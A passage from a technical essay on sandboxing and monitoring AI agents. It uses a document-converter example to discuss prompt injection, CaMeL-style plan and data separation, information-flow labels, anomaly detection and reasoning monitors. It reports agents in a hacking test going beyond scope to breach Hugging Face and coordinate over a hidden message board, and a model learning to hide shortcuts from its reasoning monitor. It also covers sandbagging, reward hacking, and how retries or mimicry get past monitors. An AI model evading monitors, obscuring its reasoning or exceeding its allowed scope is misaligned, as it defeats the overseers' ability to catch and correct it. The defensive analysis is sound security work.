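A user's words are therefore weak evidence of what the user wants, and a policy derived from those words has the same weakness. Trident treats the user's direct instructions as trusted and is not designed to defend against this attack. Given the pasted prompt, its policy model might have written a rule permitting the transfer. A sandbox that doesn't contain the login file would have stopped the transfer whatever the user asked for.

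### What one allowed address permits

Anthropic used to think of Cowork's list of allowed addresses as a filter on where data could go. After the attack that uploaded users' documents to Anthropic's own servers, the company came to see each entry as a "capability grant", because an agent allowed to contact an address can use every function there. Anthropic had to put its fix inside the virtual machine because the servers couldn't distinguish a hijacked Cowork from any other customer's program. The fix also blocks requests that would make the servers fetch something from elsewhere.

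CoSAI describes tests in which some agents that could contact only their model's provider used the provider's own web search to reach other sites. Both attacks that succeeded against Commey's system hid a secret in traffic to an allowed address.

Permission to run a command has the same problem. Claude Code once let a simple network diagnostic run without approval, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an injected instruction made the agent use it to send secrets off a programmer's machine. A better rule specifies the address or command and also the action, the object and the conditions. CoSAI would have the gym's system check whose reservation each request affects.

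### Keeping keys out of the sandbox

Agents often need a password or an access key to use another service. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends keeping the key in a proxy, a program that runs outside the agent's sandbox. The agent sends its request without the key, and the proxy checks the destination, adds the key, forwards the request and records it. Because the agent never sees the key, it can't be led to reveal it by a hostile document, a mistake or a goal of its own.

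A thief can use a copied key from anywhere until someone cancels it. CoSAI says a fixed database password and a reusable network key made the damage at Hugging Face worse. It recommends keys that work for one task and expire when the task ends.

Keys can also enter a sandbox by accident. A folder that the agent can only read may still contain passwords, and Anthropic's guide lists ten common kinds of file to remove first. A proxy prevents theft of the key but not misuse of the service, since an agent that never sees the mail password can still send a harmful email through the proxy. The company also has to limit the agent's requests.

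### A minimal grant for the converter agent

The document company wants its agent to convert each upload and deal with any that fail. The company can start with a microVM whose only network connection is a channel to a proxy, then add one right for each part of the job.

| Part of the job | What the agent gets | What it doesn't get |
|---|---|---|
| Read the upload | One file, read-only | Other uploads or the archive |
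| Write the PDF | One empty file with a size limit | Control over its final name or folder |
| Replace a missing font | A read-only set of fonts | A font server |
| Repair a damaged file | A shell, 2 GB of memory and ten minutes | Administrator rights or files from earlier jobs |
| Use its AI model | Requests to one model, through the proxy | The key, web search or file storage at the provider |
| Ask for a better scan | One message with a page number and one of eight reasons | A mailbox, free text or a choice of recipient |

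The agent can ask for a better scan without having a mailbox. It calls a small program outside the sandbox, which takes the customer's address from the upload's record, much as Trident takes the caterer's account from the vendor's record. The agent chooses only one of eight reasons (3 bits) and a page number up to 512 (9 bits), so each message contains at most 12 bits of its choosing, and it goes to the customer who sent the document. A hostile upload can cause a pointless request for a new scan, but it can't make the agent email a contract to a stranger.

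The model's provider still receives the document's text. The company can avoid this only by running a model on its own machines.

Some uploads will need something that isn't in the table, such as the password to an encrypted file. The agent should pass those to an employee instead of asking for more rights. If the company receives 1,000 uploads a day, 3% fail, and the agent can fix 90% of the failures, the employee gets three a day and has time to look at each one properly.

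The company will probably forget to grant a right the program needs at first, as Watson's team did with tcpdump, and find out when a conversion fails. To find rights that are too broad, it can run its own test program again and have it try everything in the last column.

The company can't narrow the right to write the PDF much further. An agent that fills in a page can put the wrong amount on it, whatever the rules about files and addresses.

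## Can an AI agent be divided so that what it reads cannot command it?

Tight permissions limit what the document agent can do, but a hidden line in an invoice can still influence which of the permitted actions it takes. The agent's software joins the employee's instructions and the customer's text into one sequence of tokens, and the model calculates each new token from everything before it, so it can't reliably tell the instructions from the customer's text. Marking the invoice as "data" only adds a few more tokens. A model can learn to respect such marks most of the time, but no mechanism forces it to. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular agents that people run on their own computers and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way.

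Ordinary systems do have such a mechanism. An operating system can mark a block of memory as writable or executable, but not both. If a hostile file overflows into the converter's data, the processor will not run it as code. Databases keep commands and data apart with prepared statements, which contain a blank for, say, a customer's name. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a value, so it does not run a command entered as a name. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes, however, that attackers can get around non-executable memory by reusing pieces of the program's own code.

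### Training a model to ignore hostile text

Developers train their models to ignore instructions in outside text, and this works quite well. Anthropic reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and adapted to earlier results. Repetition alone could produce that increase, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time.

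If the document company received one hostile upload a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean about one successful attack in three years. But one attacker who sent 100 uploads would have roughly a 1 in 10 chance of success.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from a different test, with 949 attack cases per model. Without any added defence, attacks succeeded in 1.5% of cases against Claude Fable 5 and in none against GPT-5.5. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the zero doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is immune. The paper cites a large public competition in which adaptive attackers had some success against every frontier model tested.

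Filters that screen text before the model reads it have the same weakness. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite injections over six rounds, telling it only whether each version had worked. A filter called PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, but 28% of the rewritten ones succeeded. Attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the user's request specified the action and all its details, and 54% of the time when it left the action to the outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The document agent's instruction to "deal with any that fail" also leaves much of the action unspecified.

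### One model plans and another reads

A different approach is to keep hostile text away from the model that holds the tools. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. The planning model receives the user's request and can use tools. The reading model processes outside text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of a customer's letter:

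1. The planning model asks the controller to fetch the letter.
2. The controller stores the letter under a name, such as VAR1, and gives the planning model only the name.
3. The planning model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller sends the letter to the reading model and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The planning model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the employee.

A hidden instruction in the letter can make the reading model write a false summary, but the reading model can't send an email, and the planning model never receives the instruction. The controller may pass the planning model an answer such as "invoice" or "contract" after checking that it is on a fixed list. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants less pleasant to use and harder to build, and because a single mistake that leaks outside text to the planning model undoes the protection.

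The pattern also has a gap that Willison missed. Outside text can still change the data the plan uses, even though it can't change the plan itself. For example, if the plan is to find an address in a letter and send a document there, an attacker who writes the letter can put in their own address.

### A plan written as a program

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind Bob about tomorrow's meeting. The planning model reads only this request and writes a short program, which in simplified form is:

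```
message = latest_email()
address = reader("What is Bob's address?", message)
send(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, a program that carries out the steps one at a time:

1. The interpreter fetches the email and attaches a label to it, recording that it came from the mailbox and may contain a stranger's text.
2. It gives the email to the reading model and accepts only an answer in the form of an email address. Because the answer depends on the email, it gets the email's label too.
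3. Before sending anything, it checks the policy, which allows "send" only to a trusted recipient. If the user's settings list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter asks the user.

Suppose the email contains a hidden order to forward the whole mailbox. The order has no effect, because the program has no step that forwards mail. If the hidden text instead gives a false address for Bob, the reading model may return that address in the correct format. The policy check then rejects it, because an unknown address from an email isn't trusted. In CaMeL's terms, the labels are a kind of capability, and the interpreter is a reference monitor for the plan.

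The division can also help with privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so the reading model can be small enough to run on the company's own machines. The provider of the planning model then never receives the customers' documents.

### What the division stops and what it costs

Researchers often test such defences on *AgentDojo*, a simulated office, bank and travel service with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences on it and found that CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that defences of this type reduce task completion by up to 30%. CaMeL is also much slower than simple filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

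Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents, in which a coordinator gives work to several specialised agents. They set no policies on what data could go where, so their results show the effect of separating the plan from the data. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
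| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When each agent had its own CaMeL, all the successful attacks worked the same way. One agent fetched hostile text and correctly treated it as data. The coordinating agent then included that text in a request to another agent, whose planning model accepted the request as if it came from the user. Anthropic warns of the same risk when a main agent trusts a helper's answer more than a raw web page because the answer came from "us". The extended version splits each request into an instruction that must not depend on any tool's output and a set of named values that the receiving planner can't read. This is much like a prepared statement with blanks.

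On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points, and the extension across agents added less than one point to it. Most failures occurred because the planner has to write the whole program before the tools return any data, so it can't add a step when the data requires one. For example, the document agent would have to list every possible repair before anyone had looked at the damaged file.

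*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* argues that planning ahead is possible even for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, which seem even less suited to it. The steps for using most programs are predictable enough for a planner to prepare branches for what might appear. The contents of the screen can then influence which branch the agent takes but can't add a new one. An attacker can still steer the agent into a harmful branch, much as attackers reuse a program's existing code when they can't run their own.

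### Labels that spread until nothing is allowed

CaMeL's labels come from information-flow control, an older method of tracking data through a program. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each value one label for secrecy and another for trust. The secrecy label can list who may read the value, and the trust label who may have written it. If an agent produces z from x and y, then

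readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

So z may go only to people who may read both sources, and anyone who could have written either source may have influenced it.

An engineer can trace which outputs of an ordinary program depend on which inputs. A model mixes everything it has read, and nobody can reliably trace which parts of its input affected a given word, so the safe assumption is that every output depends on the entire input. Suppose the document agent reads a contract that customer A and the staff may see, and then one that customer B and the staff may see. From then on, only the staff may receive anything it writes, so it can't ask either customer for a better scan. Engineers call this buildup of restrictions label explosion or label creep. Starting a new agent for each upload keeps the customers' data apart, but each agent's output is still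 untrusted once it has read one page.

FIDES delays the problem by storing a tool's result in a variable whenever reading it would change the planning model's label. The planner can open the variable if the task requires it, but doing so further restricts what it may do next. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, and with GPT-4o it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies. Practical attacks succeeded when the policy checks were off.

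Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far a better arrangement of agents can limit the spread of sensitive labels. In their model, five agents shared tasks of 20 tool calls, some of which brought in sensitive data. With four such calls, routing all messages through a central agent raised the share of calls labelled sensitive by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread, and so did adding agents, but even the ideal layout could not prevent it. Adding agents also gives the company more links to monitor, since five agents that can all talk to each other have 10 links and 20 agents have 190.

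More precise tracking might help. One proposal is to remove part of the input, run the model again and measure how much its actions change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an open research problem.

Labels can also miss influence that doesn't involve copying. Suppose the plan sets an invoice's priority to "high" if the text contains the word "urgent". The value "high" comes from the trusted plan, but the customer's text triggered it. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some such dependencies and leave the value labelled as trusted. *SPA* (2026) tracks these dependencies by adding the condition's label to everything the plan does as a result. FIDES tracks only direct copying, so someone who can watch the agent's actions may learn a little about the secrets behind them. Costa and colleagues considered a complete guarantee too restrictive because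 it would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read something secret.

### Controlled exceptions

If labels only become stricter, most agents eventually can't do their work, so engineers allow two exceptions. Declassification releases a particular piece of secret information, and endorsement lets the system treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) sets precise limits on endorsement. Endorsing a value does not make it less secret, and an endorsement has no effect if untrusted data caused the program to reach that step. Without the second rule, a hostile invoice could lead the agent to endorse it.

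A person can grant an endorsement. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten without asking again. Otherwise, the user has to approve each one separately. The user has to read the email carefully before endorsing it, because the endorsement also covers any extra task an attacker has hidden in it. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent that takes the policies into account when planning, and at best it nearly halved the number of requests to a person compared with FIDES. They left out declassification because the right decision depends too much on the situation, so their agent asks about each release separately.

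An exception can also depend on how much information a value can carry. FIDES can restrict the reading model to answering yes or no, and a policy may then let the planner act on that single bit. The document agent's request for a better scan is similarly limited to 12 bits, which encode one of eight reasons and a page number. Both messages are too small to hold a hidden instruction, but if the yes-or-no question is whether to pay the invoice, an attacker who controls the answer can still get it paid.

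### If the planning model is misaligned

FIDES and the agent from Kolluri and colleagues assume that the planning model is trustworthy. The division keeps outside text from taking control of the planner, but it doesn't restrain a planner that has goals of its own. Such a planner writes the program, and the labels mark its decisions as trusted because no outside text has influenced them.

This can make a policy weaker than it looks. Kolluri and colleagues let an agent send data out if the recipients are allowed to read it or if the decision to send came from a trusted context. The second condition lets a user deliberately share something confidential, but it would also let a misaligned planner send every contract to a stranger. Costa and colleagues note that a system can require both conditions, which would prevent that transfer but also block some sharing that the user wants.

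The division removes some of a misaligned planner's opportunities to do harm. The planner never reads the contracts, so a trigger hidden in a document can't reach it, and it can pick out a valuable contract only through the branches in its own program. A misaligned reading model can see the contracts but can't send them anywhere. It can, however, change the amount on an invoice.

The document company also has to enforce the division outside the models. Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock to run a job as stages joined by a pipe, with different rights for different stages. The kernel can then deny network access to the stage that reads the upload, whatever either model outputs.

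Any store that both stages can use may reconnect them, as the message board in OpenAI's package service did for agents in separate containers. An agent's own memory can also reconnect them over time. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in an agent's notes or working folder returns each time the agent starts, and may then look like the agent's own work. Peters-Gill and colleagues have not extended their guarantee to agents that share memory or leave each other messages. Until someone does, the document company has another reason to reset the agent after every upload. If the company keeps any notes, it can store each one with the label of its source text.

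## How well does watching behaviour reveal a component that has turned harmful?

Permissions and compartments still leave the document agent some harmful options. It must be able to write PDFs, so it can write a false one. The converter has fewer harmful options, but a hidden trigger could make it start using them at any time. The company therefore needs a way to notice changes in a component's behaviour early enough to respond.

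### Known attacks and unusual behaviour

Misuse detection compares events with a list of known attacks, as a virus scanner does. It causes fairly few false alarms, but it misses any attack not on the list. Anomaly detection compares events with a component's own past behaviour and reports whatever is unusual. It can catch a new attack, but it also reports harmless events that are new, such as a component's first contract in Thai.

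Dorothy Denning set out a general design for anomaly detection in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesised that anyone who exploits a flaw has to use the system abnormally. The design builds a statistical profile of each user and program from the system's logs. If someone replaces a program with one that contains hidden harmful code, for example, the new version may use more processor time or read more files.

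One of Denning's tests takes the average m and the standard deviation s of some measurement, and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside

m ± d × s

Suppose the converter, on an ordinary server without a sandbox, opens an average of 12 files per document, with a standard deviation of 3. If the alarm threshold is d = 4 standard deviations above the average, the alarm goes off above 24 files. A hijacked converter that searched the archive would open thousands. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 1/d² of the values lie more than d standard deviations from the average, which is 6.25% for d = 4. At 1,000 uploads a day, that could still mean up to 62 false alarms a day, although most real measurements would cause far fewer.

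The profile has to change when the component's work changes. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, warns that an attacker may use these updates to teach the system that harmful activity is normal. The component also has to be harmless when the profile is first built. If the vendor built the converter to copy documents from its first day, the profile would include the copying as normal behaviour.

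### Sequences of system calls

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, took their idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. They recorded only the sequence of system calls a program makes. Two complete runs of a program rarely match, but its code stays the same, so the same short patterns of calls recur.

Their example starts with a normal run of eight calls:

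open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

The system call mmap makes a file or a block of memory available to the program, and getrlimit returns the limit on how much of a resource the program may use. For each call, the method records which calls came one, two and three places later.

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
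| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

Suppose the fourth call in a later run is "open" instead of "mmap":

open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

The monitor looks up every pair of calls in the table and finds four missing: "open" three places after "open", "open" two places after "read", "open" directly after "open", and "getrlimit" two places after "open". A run of L calls, checked k places ahead, contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. With L = 8 and k = 3 that makes 18, so the mismatch is 4/18, or 22%.

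Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a mail delivery program that ran with administrator rights. They sent it 112 varied messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 table entries. Almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Other programs differed clearly from sendmail's profile, by roughly 5–32%.

Successful attacks were much closer to normal, with mismatches of 0.3–4.2%, because the attacked program still did most of its usual work. A harmless fault, in which two mailboxes kept forwarding messages to each other, scored 1.8%. That was higher than the scores of three of the seven attack recordings, so no threshold would have flagged every attack without also flagging the fault.

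The method also ignores the details of each call, so opening the database password file looks the same as opening a customer's upload. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may cause no unusual calls. Wagner and Soto showed in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002) that an attacker who knows how such a monitor works can make a hijacked program imitate normal traces. Inoue and Somayaji (2007) found that the table of pairs causes significantly fewer false alarms than a later version of the method that stores whole sequences, but that it may be easier to fool with imitated traces.

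This kind of profile works poorly for an AI agent with a shell. The agent may run different programs for every damaged file, so the table keeps growing, and the more patterns the table contains, the fewer will count as unusual. The converter does one job with fixed code, and the method suits it about as well as it suited sendmail.

### Why most alarms are false

Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day. Two break-ins a day affect ten records each, so 20 records in a million are hostile. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the hostile records and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

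true alarms: 20 × 0.9 = 18

false alarms: 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are true: 18 / 1,018 ≈ 1.8%

This detector catches 90% of hostile records, but about 56 of every 57 alarms are false. Judging it by the 90% while ignoring how rare hostile records are is the base-rate fallacy. Catching all 20 hostile records would raise the share of true alarms only to 2%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise it to 15%. Axelsson calculated that for two thirds of alarms to be true, even a detector that catches every intrusion can flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. In the published tests Axelsson reviewed, every anomaly detector had a false-alarm rate at least ten times too high, while some misuse detectors came close to the target.

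The people who check the alarms limit how well watching behaviour works. Research on control rooms in power stations and factories suggests that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its alerts are false. Axelsson also cites old burglars' advice to break in during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

Engineers can improve these odds without a better detector. The 18 true alarms come from only two break-ins, so a program that groups alarms by machine and time may show them as two clusters that stand out from a thousand scattered false alarms. A strict sandbox helps even more. If the converter doesn't need the network and isn't allowed to use it, almost no harmless conversion will produce a connection attempt, so even one attempt deserves an employee's full attention.

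### A simple controller that takes over

An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it in time. Lui Sha described an automatic response, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has three parts:

- A complex controller runs the machine. It performs well, but nobody has been able to verify it.
- A simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe.
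- A small decision program checks the machine's state many times a second. It hands control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover.

Suppose an opaque program is driving a warehouse vehicle towards a wall at 3 metres per second, and the simple controller can only brake, at 2 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

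v² / 2a = 3² / (2 × 2) = 2.25 metres

If the check runs ten times a second, the vehicle may travel another 0.3 metres before the next one. The decision program therefore has to switch while the wall is at least 2.55 metres away, plus a little more if the vehicle could speed up in that tenth of a second. This distance is the same whether the program it is checking is faulty, hijacked or malicious. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

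The calculation works because engineers can measure the vehicle's position and speed, and because braking always brings it to a standstill, which is safe. The document converter has a similar fallback. If it misbehaves, a small program can discard the PDF, keep the original and put the upload in an employee's queue.

Open-ended agent work seldom has such a state. Suppose the company asks an agent to move its archive to a new storage service, and a monitor stops the agent halfway. Some contracts are in the old place and some in the new one, and customers' links may lead to neither. Stopping was not safe, and no simple verified program can finish the move. The agent also can't take back an email it has already sent. The stopping distance has no clear equivalent here, since nobody can calculate how many steps an agent is from an action it can't undo.

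The company can create a safe state for some jobs by delaying their effects. The agent could work on a copy of the archive, and its messages to customers could wait ten minutes in a queue. A monitor can discard the copy before the company switches to it, and the messages before the queue releases them.

### Monitoring an agent's actions

The base rate also matters for Claude Code's automatic reviewer, which by Anthropic's figures catches about 83% of actions that go beyond the task and blocks about 0.4% of harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 goes beyond the task, then out of 100,000 actions the reviewer correctly blocks 83 and wrongly blocks about 400. That is tolerable for a coding tool, because the agent can usually try another way or ask the user, but it would be less tolerable if a security engineer had to respond to every block, day or night.

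What happens after a block affects security as much as the 83% does. Suppose an agent keeps trying different versions of a forbidden action, and the reviewer catches each one with a probability of 0.83, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is

1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 61%

If the first block ends the session, the agent's chance is 17%. That rule would also end many honest sessions, so a company might instead end the session after the second or third block.

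Reviewers can also check an agent's log afterwards. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI models found about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score by cheating. They raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of their alarms were true. If cheating were ten times rarer in everyday use and the auditors performed equally well, there would be 200 catches for roughly the same 3,000 false alarms, or one true alarm in 16. The auditors did worse on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, detecting 71–81% of cases, all of which were artificial.

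### Monitoring an agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read it for signs of trouble. The reasoning can reveal a purpose that the action alone would not. For example, logging in to Hugging Face with a valid key is ordinary, but during the July attack one agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope."

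OpenAI already had monitors that read such reasoning in many of its large training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but they did not cover the tests in which the attack began. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring system it had deployed by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

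That is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well a monitor would do against an unfamiliar incident. The comparison uses a system from after the attack, and OpenAI says it used hindsight from its review to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

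Reasoning monitors work only if the model writes down what it is doing, and training can teach it not to. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reports that it accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning in one training run. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone relying on the written reasoning would have recorded a large improvement. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had produced the same effect deliberately in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), where models penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without mentioning it. Google gives its accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.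 A developer who follows that rule can use the monitor to find problems, but has to be careful about using it to train them away.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. A reviewing model comes next, then an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. Layering has the advantage that a check needing few resources can cover everything and leave a small remainder for one that needs more. In Axelsson's office, suppose the first check catches 95% of hostile records and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It passes on 19 hostile records and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the second check also catches 95% of the hostile records it receives, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, then 18 true alarms and 10 false ones reach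 a person. The system still catches about 90% of hostile records, but 64% of its alarms are now true.

This arithmetic assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both are language models, they may both flag the same harmless but odd reasoning and miss the same well-disguised sabotage.

A monitor's alarms don't show its miss rate, because a monitor that finds 18 hostile actions may have missed two or 180. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI can't yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in open-ended real use. Developers can plant known bad actions and count how many the monitor finds. OpenAI's latest monitor scored perfectly in one such test, in which an agent tried to sabotage changes to code. That score applies only to the kinds of sabotage the testers thought of, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently outside it.

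### Warnings that did not stop the agents

OpenAI's staff and existing security tools had detected several signs of a problem before July, so OpenAI could have learned that something was wrong without a better monitor.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or its significance |
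| 27 June | A security tool reported an agent probing machines on the research network | Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym tests, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after the package service failed led to signs that someone had taken it over | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual requests involving login details | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

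Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The alert of 27 June was clearly one it failed to act on. The tool worked, and OpenAI says responders had already worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers two weeks later. In a hacking test, an agent that probes a network looks much like one that is doing its job, which may be why nobody stopped the agents. But a test, unlike most agent work, has an obvious safe state. No customer was waiting for the result, so staff could have halted the run and lost only time.

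OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts from its reasoning monitors to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, a run could continue until someone made the case for stopping it. The new rule applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to incident response.

A group of agents can do much more in half an hour than a person can. The 17,600 automated actions at Hugging Face averaged almost 150 every half hour. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Such a system needs very few false alarms, since each one stops somebody's work. The document company could adopt automatic shutdown today, because a wrongly stopped conversion only makes a customer wait until an employee has checked it.

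### What isolation hides

Companies usually watch their computers with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. It runs on each machine and records which programs start, which files they open and which network addresses they contact. It gets much of this information from the machine's kernel.

The host of a virtual machine receives only disk-block requests and network packets, without file names or commands. A virtual machine is a strong barrier partly because so little passes through it, but this also leaves endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on the host with little to examine. Business customers evaluating Claude Cowork asked why their EDR software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, and Anthropic had to explain that the isolation containing Claude also kept that software out. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic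 acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

A monitor inside the virtual machine can see file names and commands, but an agent that takes control of the guest kernel can switch the monitor off or feed it false information. Garfinkel and Rosenblum's *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003) proposed a monitor outside the virtual machine that reads the guest's memory and works out what its kernel is doing. This monitor is harder to switch off, but it has to interpret memory that an attacker may have altered, and it adds complicated code to the trusted side of the barrier.

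The document company can avoid much of this difficulty because everything its agent exchanges with the outside goes through the proxy. The proxy can record each message and each request to the AI model in full, and the company can keep these records where the agent can't change them. These records don't show which commands the agent runs inside its microVM, so the program that passes the model's commands to the shell should also run outside the microVM and copy each command to the log. The log will then show that the agent started a script, but not everything the script did.

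*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI companies quickly tightened their barriers after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do. Strengthening a barrier can make detection harder, so a company that does this should check at the same time which of its detection tools still work.

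### A monitor that crashed the computers it protected

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software needs broad access to work, and its customers usually can't read its code. Falcon, an EDR product from the American security company CrowdStrike, runs partly inside the Windows kernel, where it can observe every program and is hard for an attacker to switch off. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty Falcon update that crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft, including computers at airlines, banks and hospitals.

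The update contained only data, a new set of patterns for Falcon to look for. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, the new patterns used 21 input values but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read memory outside the list of inputs. In an ordinary program, such a mistake usually crashes only that program, but this one happened in the kernel and crashed the whole machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing at startup before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

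The failure did not involve an attack. Customers could delay new versions of Falcon's program, but this kind of pattern update went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages and gives customers more control over them. Security vendors can also reduce the danger by splitting the software into a small part in the kernel that collects events and an ordinary process that interprets them. A mistake in the interpreter then stops the monitoring but leaves the computer running.

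An AI model that reviews another model's work is also an opaque component. It reads text that the agent wrote or copied from a customer's upload, so a hidden line in an invoice may target the reviewer as well as the agent. The document company should therefore give its reviewer only a read-only copy of the log and the power to pause a conversion. A faulty or deceived reviewer can then miss an attack or delay work. Since the log quotes customers' contracts, the reviewer also needs its own sandbox, which should let out only its alarms and its requests to the model.

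## Which assumptions fail when the component may work against its container?

Engineers design a container with some opponent in mind. For the document converter, the worst opponents are an outsider with a hostile file and a vendor who planted a trigger. Neither can do much to adjust the attack once the converter is running without a network connection. The usual defences therefore rely on six assumptions, which engineers seldom write down:

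- The component has a fixed function. The converter turns one file into another.
- Finding a new flaw is slow and costly. A thief who wants one company's invoices probably won't spend months studying the kernel beneath them.
- Attempts are few, because someone has to prepare each hostile file and a failed one may cause a crash that an employee notices.
- Separate copies act separately. Two converters in two microVMs have no way to help each other.
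- Defensive layers fail independently, so getting past one makes the next no easier.
- The component can't persuade the people in charge of it.

All six assumptions are reasonable for the converter, but an AI agent weakens each of them. The evidence for this is much stronger for some assumptions than for others.

### A job without fixed limits

An agent gets its task from a conversation and may pick up more instructions as it works. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this to a web page that loads more code while it is open. Browsers can handle such a page because each script comes from a web address, and the site's owner can list the addresses the page may load from. But an instruction an agent finds in a document often has no reliable mark of origin, and most current agents have no dependable way to give it less authority than the user's words.

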